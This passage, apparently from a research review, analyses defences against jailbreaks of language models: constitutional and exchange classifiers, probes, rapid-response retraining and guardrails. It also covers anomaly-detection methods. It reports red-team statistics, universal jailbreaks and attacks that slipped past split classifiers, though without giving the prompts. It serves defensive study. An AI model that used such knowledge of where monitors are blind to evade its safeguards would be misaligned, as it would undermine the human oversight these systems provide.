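The red teamers spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions, but none answered all ten. No report answered more than five in the full detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. It showed that a classifier can withstand prolonged attack if its operator accepts a very large number of false alarms.

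A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much more practical. Automated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with only refusal training and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. False alarms disproportionately affected people with legitimate chemistry questions. The classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of chemistry conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use, and flagged 26% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in a benchmark called GPQA.

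The automated test covers new attacks, because it includes a held-out set of 5,681 attempts that used techniques Sharma and colleagues had left out of augmentation. The output classifiers did even better on this set than on familiar techniques. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the techniques were new only to the input classifier, since the resulting answers need not differ from those in the training data. The method should work this way if attackers can change the request more easily than the information they want. The result may also overstate the classifiers' ability, because Sharma and colleagues suspect that some of these attacks damaged the model's answers and so made them look suspicious.

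The test is limited evidence about unseen attacks because every attempt sought answers to the same ten chemical-weapons questions, so it covered new forms of attack but no new kind of harm. Sharma and colleagues also chose the alarm thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak collection, which may have made the result look slightly better than it would on attacks they had never seen.

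Human attackers eventually found universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge against an early chemical-weapons system, in which 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions. Only four of them got answers to all eight, and each spent at least 33 hours doing so, with an average of 50. Most of their answers had less detail than an unguarded model would give, though these four probably moved on as soon as each answer passed.

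### A cheaper system that reads both sides

A system with separate input and output classifiers can miss attacks because each classifier checks only half of the conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report attacks in which neither half looked harmful alone. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This took 50% more compute, so they added a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it. Many false alarms are tolerable at this first stage, because the first classifier sends suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier instead of refusing them.

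In the final system, the first stage is an activation probe on all layers of the guarded model. If a harmful conversation and a harmless one begin with the same words, training with ordinary cross-entropy loss pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for the innocent opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's loss by e^z, where z is the probe's raw score (before conversion into a probability), averaged over 16 tokens. If the opening has a raw score of −4 and a later passage has a score of 2, the opening receives only about 0.25% of the weight, so the label "harmful" hardly affects how the probe learns to score it.

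The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier, and the system then combines their scores with nearly equal weights. The probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the combination beat either one alone in tests on recorded attacks.

Red teamers attacked each design. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

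| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Cost relative to older design | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is very large, and there is little reason to doubt it. The gain in robustness is harder to judge because so few vulnerabilities were found. If the final system were as vulnerable per attempt as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and payments also changed between rounds. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma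 and colleagues reported, but their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Most of that improvement therefore came from something other than the new design.

No red teamer found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. No attack on the intermediate two-stage system counted as a universal jailbreak under the programme's rules either, but outside experts broke that system with considerable effort and automated tools. Whether a red-teaming programme finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on who takes part.

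### Retraining from a few examples

If a new jailbreak gets through, the method in *Rapid Response* turns even a single example into a large training set. A language model summarises how the jailbreak works and writes imitations aimed at other harmful requests, about 1,000 for each strategy. The guard then trains on these imitations and on harmless prompts.

Training the guard on imitations of one example from each of six attack strategies reduced the success rate of further attacks by 99.6% on average. The reduction was 93.6% for altered versions of the strategies that the guard had not seen. Much of this improvement came from the imitations. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was about 12% when the guard trained only on repeated copies of the original examples and 1.3% when it trained on the full set of imitations. Text-matching patterns written by a language model also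 stopped most of the original attacks, but their effectiveness fell considerably more than the trained guard's against the altered ones.

These altered versions are still derived from attacks in the training data, so the experiment measures how quickly a defender can recover from a new strategy, not whether the guard would have caught it the first time. If a single answer can cause serious harm, even fast retraining would come too late to prevent it.

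Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from its red-teaming programme, split by date. Training on imitations of the earlier half reduced the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. A new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to make and another hour or two to evaluate, although deployment could add days. The false-alarm rate on difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Because the later attacks were real, this is a better test than one that uses variants designed by researchers. But they came from the same programme and targeted the same system, and many probably built on earlier ideas.

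In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 real-world jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining a detector on its own labels for each week's new prompts reduced the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with no human labels after the first month.

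The result is impressive for such a simple method, but it depends on attacks changing gradually. Part of the dataset consists of jailbreaks sampled daily according to their popularity on a website, so popular templates probably recur for long periods. Piet and colleagues acknowledge that self-labelling fails on wholly new attacks. A separate monitor that uses no labelled training data did catch some of these.

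*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a production guardrail from the security company Sangfor that also learns from generated examples. Software agents use at least 30 examples of a confirmed threat to generate about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmless. For a new category of harm, all the harmless conversations are about the same subject as the harmful ones, so the guardrail can't tell them apart by topic. Retraining takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the old manual process, and between April and June 2026 the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without passing them to staff.

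Sangfor's results also show how the guardrail performed on each threat just before training on it. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine recall with the share of flagged conversations that are harmful.

| New threat, in order of arrival | Original guardrail | After training on earlier threats | After training on this threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
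| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Obfuscated jailbreaks | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training on other threats added only 3 to 11 points, while a few dozen examples of the threat itself were enough to nearly solve it. Supervised training therefore worked very well once examples of a new harm were available, but did little to prepare a monitor for harms it hadn't seen. The 16 to 24 hours also exclude the time before anyone noticed the threat.

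A low score in the table can come from missing harmful requests or from flagging harmless ones. The original guardrail caught only 42.6% of harmful gambling requests. It caught 97.4% of role-play jailbreaks but flagged 66.9% of harmless role-play, as if the unfamiliar style were a sign of harm. After retraining, it caught about the same share of role-play jailbreaks and flagged only 1.7% of harmless role-play.

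*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tries to avoid waiting for a human by retraining automatically on prompts that look unfamiliar. In its own tests, it adapted to new jailbreaks in fewer updates than Llama Guard. In Sangfor's tests, it flagged neither kind of misinformation as unusual, so it never retrained on them, and its F1 score for the territorial kind was 18.8. Sangfor was testing a rival to its own system, so it had an interest in the outcome. Still, the failure is unsurprising, since the harm lies in what the text claims and the text otherwise reads normally.

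### Attacks and harms that the data leaves out

Learning harm from labels requires some agreement about what harm is. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) had seven automated judges label about 563,000 prompt-response pairs. Agreement among the judges was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to about 0.8 after they discarded the disputed cases, which made up 45% of the data. A classifier trained on the rest would have clean labels but few hard cases to learn from. Some of the disagreement arose because the judges used different definitions of harm. Having them all use a single constitution would remove that source of disagreement, at least for a subject as narrow as chemical weapons.

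A more serious objection is that a generated dataset still reflects the attacks its makers imagined. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, detecting malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. A detector tuned on synthetic data had an average AUROC of 0.97 on one set of simple prompts, but its AUROC was 0.57, close to chance, on a benchmark in which models act as agents. A second detector trained on the same synthetic data scored only 0.05 higher on the agent benchmark, which suggests the data was a large part of the problem.

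Defenders of synthetic data reply that varying the training examples matters more than predicting future attacks. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers generally became more robust with more training data and more kinds of augmentation, and that larger input classifiers lost less accuracy on held-out techniques. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a model's refusal training by generating disguised harmful requests before real attackers think of them. Anthropic expects that defending against one category of jailbreak can help against entirely new ones, and cites the held-out test by Sharma and colleagues as evidence.

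That evidence supports the reply for new ways of asking about a harm the rules already cover, but not for new harms. The chemical-weapons classifier learned from its constitution to allow requests for ransomware, and no amount of augmentation would change that. An operator can add a rule about ransomware before any attack happens, but only if someone has thought of that harm.

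## The case for using known attacks to sharpen a model of normal use

Past attacks can show where a model of normal use accepts too much, even if future attacks look quite different. This suggests a middle position between benign-only detection and supervised classification, in which the detector starts from a description of normal data and labelled attacks are used to adjust it. Anything far from normal use still counts as suspicious, including misuse nobody has anticipated.

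The literature usually calls such methods semi-supervised, because only part of the training data has labels. They are already common in factory inspection. *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (2025) describes most of them as extensions of methods that need no labelled defects. The aim is to improve detection of known defects without losing the ability to catch new ones.

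### Starting from a classifier or from normal data

Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues (2014), in *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection*, argue that it matters what kind of model a method starts from. Many earlier methods started with a supervised classifier and added unlabelled data, usually assuming that points in the same cluster share a label. Such a method learns to tell the known classes apart, but it is not trained to reject a new cluster that appears later.

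Görnitz and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial points on a plane. When the training and test data contained the same clusters of anomalies, the classifier-based methods clearly beat a detector that used no labels. The researchers then removed two of the three anomaly clusters from the training data. The classifier-based methods now did worse than the label-free detector, which scored only about 40%. The researchers' own method, SSAD, beat all of them.

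Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, illustrate the failure with a classifier trained on healthy patients and on sick patients with high blood pressure. At a very low blood pressure, the density of healthy patients might be 0.02 and that of the known sick patients 0.0001. Because the second density is so close to zero, Bayes' rule implies that the classifier will call such a reading healthy, even though it is rare among healthy patients too.

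Their remedy is to add random points, spread evenly over the range of possible inputs, and label them as anomalies. If the range runs from 0 to 1, these points have a density of 1 everywhere. When they make up half of the anomaly class, its density at the low pressure becomes (0.0001 + 1)/2, or about 0.5. That is 25 times the density of healthy patients there, so the classifier now flags the reading. In Bayes' rule, a(x) now combines the specific assumption that attacks resemble past ones with the vague assumption that they could be anywhere.

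In tests on five datasets, Lau and colleagues found that the random points can improve detection of both known and unknown anomalies. Random points may help less with language, because almost no random string of words resembles a plausible jailbreak.

SSAD avoids the problem by keeping a closed boundary around the normal data. It builds on a benign-only method called support vector data description (SVDD), which fits a small sphere around most of the training data after mapping it into a new space. An input's anomaly score is its squared distance from the centre minus the squared radius R². SSAD chooses the sphere that minimises

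R² − κγ + η₁·Σξ + η₂·Σξ*.

The first sum penalises unlabelled examples that fall outside the sphere. The second penalises labelled examples that are on the wrong side of the surface (normal examples outside, attacks inside) or closer to it than a margin γ. The constants η₁ and η₂ weight these penalties, and κ weights the reward for a wide margin.

For example, suppose normal inputs lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the "sphere" is the interval from 0 to 4. A labelled attack at 3.5 falls inside it. SSAD can shrink the interval to 0 to 3, which excludes the attack but causes a false alarm at 4. A new attack at −5 is outside both intervals, but a classifier that had learned to flag everything above 3.25 would miss it.

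### A test on disguised web attacks

Görnitz and colleagues also tested SSAD on ten days of web traffic from a German research institute. They used the hacking toolkit Metasploit to generate attacks from 27 classes, mostly buffer overflows and code injections. Each training set had 966 normal connections and 34 attacks, and no attack class appeared in both training and test data. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve for false-positive rates up to 1%, where a perfect score is 100%.

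SVDD detected the plain attacks as well as SSAD did, so labels didn't help there. Görnitz and colleagues then disguised the attacks by adding headers that are common in ordinary web requests, and SVDD's score dropped to 70%. SSAD separated the disguised attacks from normal traffic almost perfectly once a random 15% of the training examples had labels, which would include only about five attacks. When an algorithm chose which examples to label, favouring those near the boundary and in regions with few labels, 3% was enough, which is 30 connections for a human to check.

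The gain is large for so little labelling, but the test favoured SSAD. The training attacks had the same disguise as the test attacks, so SSAD could have learned from the labels to recognise attacks disguised that way. The SVDD detector also learned from data in which 3.4% of the connections were unmarked attacks, and it might have done better with clean data. This experiment did not include a supervised classifier, so only the artificial data support the claim that SSAD handles new kinds of anomaly better than a classifier does.

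### Training an autoencoder to rebuild attacks badly

An ordinary autoencoder can't make use of labelled attacks. If they are in its training data, it learns to rebuild them, and their reconstruction error falls. Angiulli, Fassetti and Ferragina (2023), in *Reconstruction Error-based Anomaly Detection with Few Outlying Examples*, solve this by giving the autoencoder a different target for each kind of input. With every number in the input scaled to between 0 and 1, the loss of their method, AE–SAD, is

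||x − x̂||² for a normal input and λ·||(1 − x) − x̂||² for a labelled anomaly,

where x̂ is the rebuilt copy and λ sets the weight of the anomalies. The autoencoder thus learns to copy normal inputs and to invert anomalies, turning an image into its photographic negative. A labelled anomaly (0.9, 0.2) should come out as (0.1, 0.8), which gives a reconstruction error of 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. After training, the anomaly score is the usual reconstruction error.

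In one experiment, Angiulli and colleagues treated handwritten eights as normal and added 100 labelled anomalies from among the digits 1, 3, 5 and 9. The table shows the AUROC for each anomalous digit.

| Digit | Labelled examples in training | Ordinary autoencoder | AE–SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.278 | 0.985 |
| 3 | yes | 0.942 | 0.996 |
| 5 | yes | 0.937 | 0.993 |
| 9 | yes | 0.886 | 0.996 |
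| 0 | no | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| 2 | no | 0.972 | 0.977 |
| 4 | no | 0.943 | 0.990 |
| 6 | no | 0.953 | 0.970 |
| 7 | no | 0.928 | 0.992 |

The ordinary autoencoder rebuilt images of the digit 1 better than the eights it had trained on, presumably because a single stroke is so simple. Labels corrected this failure, and that correction accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement if every digit counts equally. The average for the unseen digits rose only from 0.957 to 0.984, and most of that gain came from 4 and 7. AE–SAD inverted many sevens as if they were known anomalies. Angiulli and colleagues suggest that the model treated sevens as more similar to the labelled digits than to eights.

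Labels also helped when the training data contained anomalies wrongly marked as normal, as the logs of a deployed chatbot would. Angiulli and colleagues treated images of the digit 3 as normal and used labelled images of 4, 5 and 6 as anomalies. They then added more images of 4, 5 and 6 that were wrongly marked as normal. As these mislabelled images rose from 0.25% to 12.5% of the number of true 3s, the ordinary autoencoder's AUROC fell from 0.944 to 0.864, while AE–SAD's fell only from 0.968 to 0.955. However, the mislabelled anomalies were of the same kinds as the labelled ones, so this doesn't show that labels help when the normal data contains an unknown kind of misuse.

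AE–SAD did much worse on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. With eight labelled anomalies from a single class, it beat the ordinary autoencoder in almost every comparison, but its AUROC ranged only from 0.48 to 0.75, depending on which class was treated as normal.

### When labelled attacks make a detector worse

Labelled anomalies can also make a detector worse. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, trained one autoencoder on 6,000 images of tops from the clothing dataset Fashion-MNIST. They trained others on the same tops plus, for each autoencoder, 600 labelled images of one other item, with a loss that penalised accurate reconstruction of those 600 images. The table shows the share of images of each item that the autoencoders flagged at a 5% false-positive rate.

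| Item | Tops only | Tops and labelled shirts | Tops and labelled sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 12% | 72% | 13% |
| Pullover | 19% | 84% | 21% |
| Coat | 15% | 92% | 16% |
| Dress | 11% | 20% | 11% |
| Bag | 70% | 52% | 84% |
| Trousers | 59% | 7% | 58% |
| Boot | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Sandal | 82% | 46% | 100% |
| Sneaker | 74% | 47% | 100% |

Training on shirts, which look much like tops, greatly improved detection of shirts, pullovers and coats, but the autoencoder then missed nearly all the trousers and about half of the sandals and sneakers. Training on sneakers, which look nothing like tops, improved detection of other footwear and did almost no harm to detection of other items.

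Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies close to the normal data force large changes in how the detector scores all inputs. Suppose a detector takes two measurements of each input and adds up their squared deviations from average. Normal inputs deviate by at most 1 in each measurement, so they score at most 2, and the threshold is set there. The detector misses an attack that deviates by 1.3 in the first measurement alone, which scores 1.69, but catches one that deviates by 2 in the second alone, which scores 4. If engineers label the first attack and retrain, the detector might learn to weight the first measurement nine times as heavily. The labelled attack then scores 15.2, but normal inputs can score up to 10, so the threshold has to rise to 10 and the detector misses the second attack, which still scores 4.

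The same thing happened with real attacks on mobile phone networks, in which someone misuses part of the radio spectrum. Deep SVDD, a benign-only neural network that scores inputs by their distance from a centre, caught 99% of wideband attacks and almost no narrowband ones. Ye and colleagues compared it with Deep SAD, which also pushes labelled anomalies away from the centre. When trained with 2,000 labelled narrowband attacks of one type, Deep SAD caught at least 93% of both narrowband types, but its detection of the two wideband types fell to 38% and 50%. Training with labelled wideband attacks caused no such drop, but it hardly improved detection of narrowband attacks.

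A more varied set of labels reduces the harm. With equal numbers of labelled shirts and sneakers, the autoencoder flagged more sandals, boots and bags than it did without labels, though its recall on trousers still fell from 59% to 22%. Repeating a few labelled anomalies too often in training may cause similar harm. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) warn in *AnoOnly* that some methods do this to balance the plentiful normal data, and so overfit to those anomalies and become worse at detecting unseen types.

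This is a problem for anyone running a misuse monitor, because the attacks most worth labelling are those a benign-only detector misses. These tend to resemble normal use, which is where Ye and colleagues found the most damage. Ordinary validation could easily miss that damage. If the validation set contains only known attacks, the operator sees recall on "shirts" rise from 12% to 72% but doesn't see how recall on "trousers" changed.

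Known attacks seem to help detect unseen attacks that share features with them, but can make detection of others worse. The more encouraging experiments are consistent with this pattern. The new web attacks were disguised in the same way as the labelled ones, and the sevens were probably easier to detect because they resembled other labelled digits.

### How many labels, and for which anomalies

There is little general advice on when labels are worth using. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) finds no guidelines for choosing between the approaches by the amount of data available, except for specific problems such as finding defects in images. The broadest early evidence is *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), which compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets. Fourteen of the algorithms used no labels, but they were not strictly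 benign-only because the data they learned from contained unmarked anomalies.

With labels for only 1% of the training anomalies, semi-supervised methods had a median AUROC of 0.756, compared with 0.608 for supervised classifiers. Most semi-supervised methods beat the best unsupervised method at that level, whereas most supervised classifiers needed labels for 10% of the anomalies to do so. These results show that semi-supervised methods use scarce labels efficiently, but they are weak evidence about unseen attacks. Han and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the training and test anomalies were of the same kinds.

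They also generated artificial anomalies of four types, which gave a very different result.

| Type of anomaly | How it differs from normal data | Which methods did better |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Same centre, but more widely scattered | Best method without labels |
| Global | Spread evenly over the whole range of values | Best method without labels |
| Dependency | Usual relations between features are missing | Best method without labels |
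| Clustered | A group of similar points away from the normal data | Methods with labels |

For local anomalies, the best method was local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours. All but one of the methods that used labels did worse, even when every training anomaly was labelled. Han and colleagues explain that local anomalies differ from one another, so a few examples can't represent the rest. Clustered anomalies are alike, so a few labelled examples describe them well. If thousands of people copy a jailbreak template, their attacks would probably form a cluster, while attacks that people invent separately might not.

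The advantage of methods without labels comes partly from hindsight, because Han and colleagues picked the best of 14 for each type of anomaly. To make the same choice, an operator would have to know beforehand which type to expect, and none of the 14 was statistically better than all the others across the 57 datasets. The AUROC of these methods also fell by a median of 16.4% when the data contained six copies of each anomaly, compared with 0.05% for semi-supervised methods. A popular jailbreak that appears many times in unfiltered logs could similarly weaken a monitor that learns from them.

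Newer results are less favourable to the middle position. Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026), including several of the ADBench researchers, tested 36 algorithms using 61 datasets in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*. They found that specialised semi-supervised methods lead only when labels are extremely scarce. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a method catches more anomalies with fewer false alarms. On tabular data with 1% of anomalies labelled, the specialised method DevNet scored 0.555 and the best ordinary classifier, CatBoost, scored 0.521. With 10% labelled, CatBoost led all methods with 0.715. With every anomaly labelled, CatBoost scored 0.883 and DevNet scored 0.722.

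Yao and colleagues also report that general classifiers and tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained to make predictions from tables, outperform the specialised methods when the test data depart from the training distribution. This is hard to reconcile with Görnitz and colleagues' claim that a detector must start from normal data to cope with novelty. Pretraining may partly explain this, because a pretrained model doesn't have to learn to generalise from one small dataset. A misuse classifier fine-tuned from a language model is also pretrained, so in that respect it is closer to these models than to the support vector machine that failed in 2014.

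*Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for data recorded over time, such as sensor readings. On five datasets, a deliberately simple supervised network had an average score 39% higher than that of methods trained only on normal data, and it kept its advantage when labels were few. The study trained on earlier data and tested on later data, as an operator would have to. But it didn't hold out any type of anomaly from training, so the later anomalies may have been repeats of earlier ones.

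## What network intrusion experiments show when an attack type is held out

The belief that benign-only detectors handle new attacks better rests largely on held-out attack tests in network security. Researchers usually report how much worse a detector does on unseen attacks than on known ones. Benign-only detectors do well on that measure partly because they train on no attacks, so holding one out doesn't change their training, regardless of how many attacks they catch.

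### Losing less and detecting more

The usual name for this loss is degradation:

degradation = performance on known attacks − performance on unseen attacks.

In the cleanest comparison, researchers train a supervised classifier on data that includes one attack type, such as port scans, and measure how well it detects that type. They then retrain it without those examples and measure again. They can use AUROC, recall at a fixed false-positive rate, or any other measure where higher is better.

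This procedure removes nothing from a benign-only detector's training data, which never contained port scans. The retrained detector is the same as before, apart from random variation in training, so it gives each port scan the same score and its degradation is zero. This is true of every benign-only detector, good or bad, and no experiment is needed to show it. A program that assigns random scores regardless of its input also has zero degradation, with an AUROC of 0.5 both times.

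The same reasoning explains why, in a 2020 comparison by Zoppi and colleagues, detectors that learn without labels scored no differently on a wide pool of unknown attacks than on single attacks. Without labels, a detector can't treat a familiar attack differently from an unfamiliar one.

The one exception is when engineers choose an autoencoder's size or threshold by checking which setting catches the most known attacks. This partly tunes the detector to those attacks, so it may do slightly worse on others.

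Low degradation is useful because it means a detector's test results better predict its performance on new attacks. But an operator who wants to stop new attacks needs to know the level of that performance, not just how far it fell. Suppose a classifier's AUROC falls from 0.99 on known attacks to 0.90 on unseen ones, while an autoencoder scores 0.80 on both. The classifier degrades more but is still better at detecting the unseen attacks.

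### One attack class at a time on three datasets

Rasyidi and colleagues compared a benign-only autoencoder with a supervised classifier on three network datasets. The classifier used the same encoder design as the autoencoder, with one output neuron added, so the two networks are similar. However, this small neural network was the only supervised method in the comparison. To test detection of new attacks, they left one attack class at a time out of training, then tested only on that class and normal traffic.

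The table gives AUROCs. The spread is the standard deviation across the held-out attack classes.

| Dataset | Detector | All attacks | Held-out attacks | Drop | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | Classifier | 0.972 | 0.935 | 0.037 | 0.07 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Autoencoder | 0.898 | 0.833 | 0.065 | 0.16 |
| NSL-KDD | Classifier | 0.883 | 0.760 | 0.123 | 0.27 |
| NSL-KDD | Autoencoder | 0.960 | 0.945 | 0.015 | 0.05 |
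| CIC-IDS2017 | Classifier | 0.999 | 0.850 | 0.149 | 0.19 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Autoencoder | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.096 | 0.14 |

The autoencoder loses less of its score than the classifier on two of the three datasets, but it scores higher on unseen attacks only on NSL-KDD. On CIC-IDS2017, the classifier's score drops 1.5 times as much as the autoencoder's but is still 0.004 higher, which is practically a tie. On UNSW-NB15, the classifier loses less of its score and detects more attacks.

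NSL-KDD is also the dataset on which the classifier was already behind when it had examples of every attack class. One likely reason is that the official test set contains specific attacks that the training set lacks. The classifier's score of 0.883 "with all attacks known" would then partly reflect attacks that were not in its training data.

The autoencoder's own drop needs explaining, since it trained only on normal traffic and should lose nothing. The cause is a change in averaging. For the "all attacks" column, Rasyidi and colleagues pooled every attack in the test set, so common attacks counted most. For the held-out column, they computed an AUROC for each class and took the plain mean, so a rare class counted as much as a common one. For any fixed detector, the pooled AUROC is

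A = (n₁A₁ + n₂A₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …),

where n₁ is the number of attacks in the first class and A₁ is the detector's AUROC on that class. If 90 attacks belong to a class with an AUROC of 0.95 and 10 belong to a class with an AUROC of 0.45, the pooled value is 0.90 and the plain mean is 0.70. The detector appears to lose 0.20 although nothing about it has changed.

The autoencoder's drops of 0.065, 0.015 and 0.096 show only that it does worse on rarer attack classes. The classifier's drops combine that effect with the effect of novelty, in unknown proportions. To separate the two, Rasyidi and colleagues would have had to average the fully trained classifier's results by class as well. The held-out column avoids this problem because it measures both detectors the same way, so it is better evidence.

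They also argue that detectors trained only on normal traffic are more reliable because their scores vary less from one unseen attack to another. That is true on NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS2017, but on UNSW-NB15 the autoencoder's spread is more than twice the classifier's. The classifier's spread of 0.27 around a mean of 0.76 on NSL-KDD suggests that it was close to chance, or worse, on at least one class. The spreads in the full tests are far smaller, at most about 0.01, but they measure variation between five training runs, so they can't be compared with the spreads across attack classes.

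The paper's main subject is a third detector, an autoencoder with a simulated quantum circuit in its encoder. Its AUROCs on held-out attacks were 0.845, 0.949 and 0.849, each slightly above the ordinary autoencoder's. According to the abstract, it generalizes better than supervised baselines, but by mean AUROC this is true only on NSL-KDD.

### A collapse that rests on eleven connections

Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, report a much worse failure of supervised training. They used Lycos2017, a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 in which each entry, called a flow, summarises one network connection. The training data included half of the flows in 11 attack classes. Two other classes, Heartbleed and SQL injection, appeared only in the test data. Heartbleed reads a server's memory through a flaw in its encryption software.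 In SQL injection, an attacker slips database commands into a web form.

The table gives mean AUROCs over 20 training runs. DUAD is an autoencoder that repeatedly clusters its training data to remove outliers. DUAD, the ordinary autoencoder and the distance-based Deep SVDD all learn from benign traffic. CLAD is the method Wilkie and colleagues propose.

| Detector | Known classes | Unseen classes | Heartbleed | SQL injection |
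|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | 0.9996 | 0.534 | 0.072 | 0.996 |
| Autoencoder | 0.857 | 0.841 | 0.995 | 0.686 |
| DUAD | 0.935 | 0.936 | 0.987 | 0.884 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.736 | 0.852 | 0.986 | 0.718 |
| CLAD | 0.9999 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

On average, the supervised network went from almost perfect on known attacks to almost useless on unseen ones, while the autoencoder hardly changed. But the supervised network's average AUROC of 0.534 on unseen attacks combines two very different results. It detected SQL injection nearly as well as the attacks in its training data, and far better than the autoencoder did. On Heartbleed its AUROC was 0.072, much worse than chance, which means it rated a random benign flow as more suspicious than a random Heartbleed flow about 93% of the time. If Wilkie and colleagues had withheld only SQL injection, their experiment would have favoured supervised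 training by a wide margin.

The two detectors' false-positive rates at 95% recall differ just as much. To reach that recall on Heartbleed, the supervised network would have to flag 99.4% of benign traffic and the autoencoder 2.3%. For SQL injection, the supervised network would have to flag 0.6% and the autoencoder 34.7%.

Deep SVDD shows why degradation can mislead. Its AUROC rises from 0.736 on "known" attacks to 0.852 on "unseen" ones, so its degradation is negative. The two withheld classes were easier for it to detect, on average, than the other eleven. Novelty can't explain the rise, because every attack was new to it.

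SQL injection was probably not very new to the supervised network either. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2017*, which documents the original recording, the attack ran from 10:40 to 10:42 on a Thursday morning. Between 9:20 and 10:35, the same machine had attacked the same web server with password guessing and cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages. Both of those attacks were in the training data. Heartbleed was less similar to the attacks in the training data, and it targeted a different machine.

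### How CLAD learns from attacks without modelling them

CLAD stands for Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection. It is a version of the middle position, since it builds a model of normal traffic and uses labelled attacks to sharpen it. A neural network turns each flow into a list of numbers, which CLAD treats as a direction in space. The distance between two flows is

d = (1 − cos θ) / 2,

where θ is the angle between their directions. The distance is 0 for flows that point the same way, 0.5 for flows at right angles and 1 for flows that point in opposite directions.

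Training takes a batch of flows and gives each benign flow in it the loss

(average of d² to the other benign flows) + (average of (1 − d)² to the attacks).

The first term shrinks as benign flows move together, and the second shrinks as attacks move to the opposite side. Suppose a benign flow has a distance of 0.1 from another benign flow and 0.5 from an attack. Its loss is 0.1² + (1 − 0.5)² = 0.26. If training moves the attack to a distance of 0.9, the loss falls to 0.1² + (1 − 0.9)² = 0.02. Because the terms are squared, the pairs furthest from where they should be affect the loss most.

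After training, the engineers compute the average direction of the benign flows and score each new flow by its angle to that average. A new attack gets a high score if it falls outside the tight cluster of benign flows, even if it resembles no known attack.

Wilkie and colleagues expect unseen attacks to lie roughly at right angles to the benign average, but their measurements on two other withheld classes don't fit that very well. The average value of 1 − cos θ was 0.004 for benign flows, 0.043 for the withheld attacks and 1.92 for known attacks. A right angle would give 1, while 0.043 corresponds to an angle of about 17 degrees. CLAD could distinguish the new attacks from benign traffic because the benign cluster was so tight, but they were much closer to benign traffic than to the known attacks. A modest change in benign traffic might close the gap between it and the new attacks.

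A Siamese network also learns from distances between pairs of flows, but its loss groups every class, including attacks. It scored 0.997 on SQL injection but only 0.692 on Heartbleed, where CLAD scored 0.996, which suggests that the design of the loss matters. CLAD also avoided the damage that biased labels can do to detection of other attacks, at least on these two classes. Wilkie and colleagues haven't tested CLAD with mislabelled training data or against attackers who try to evade it.

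### What 23 test examples can support

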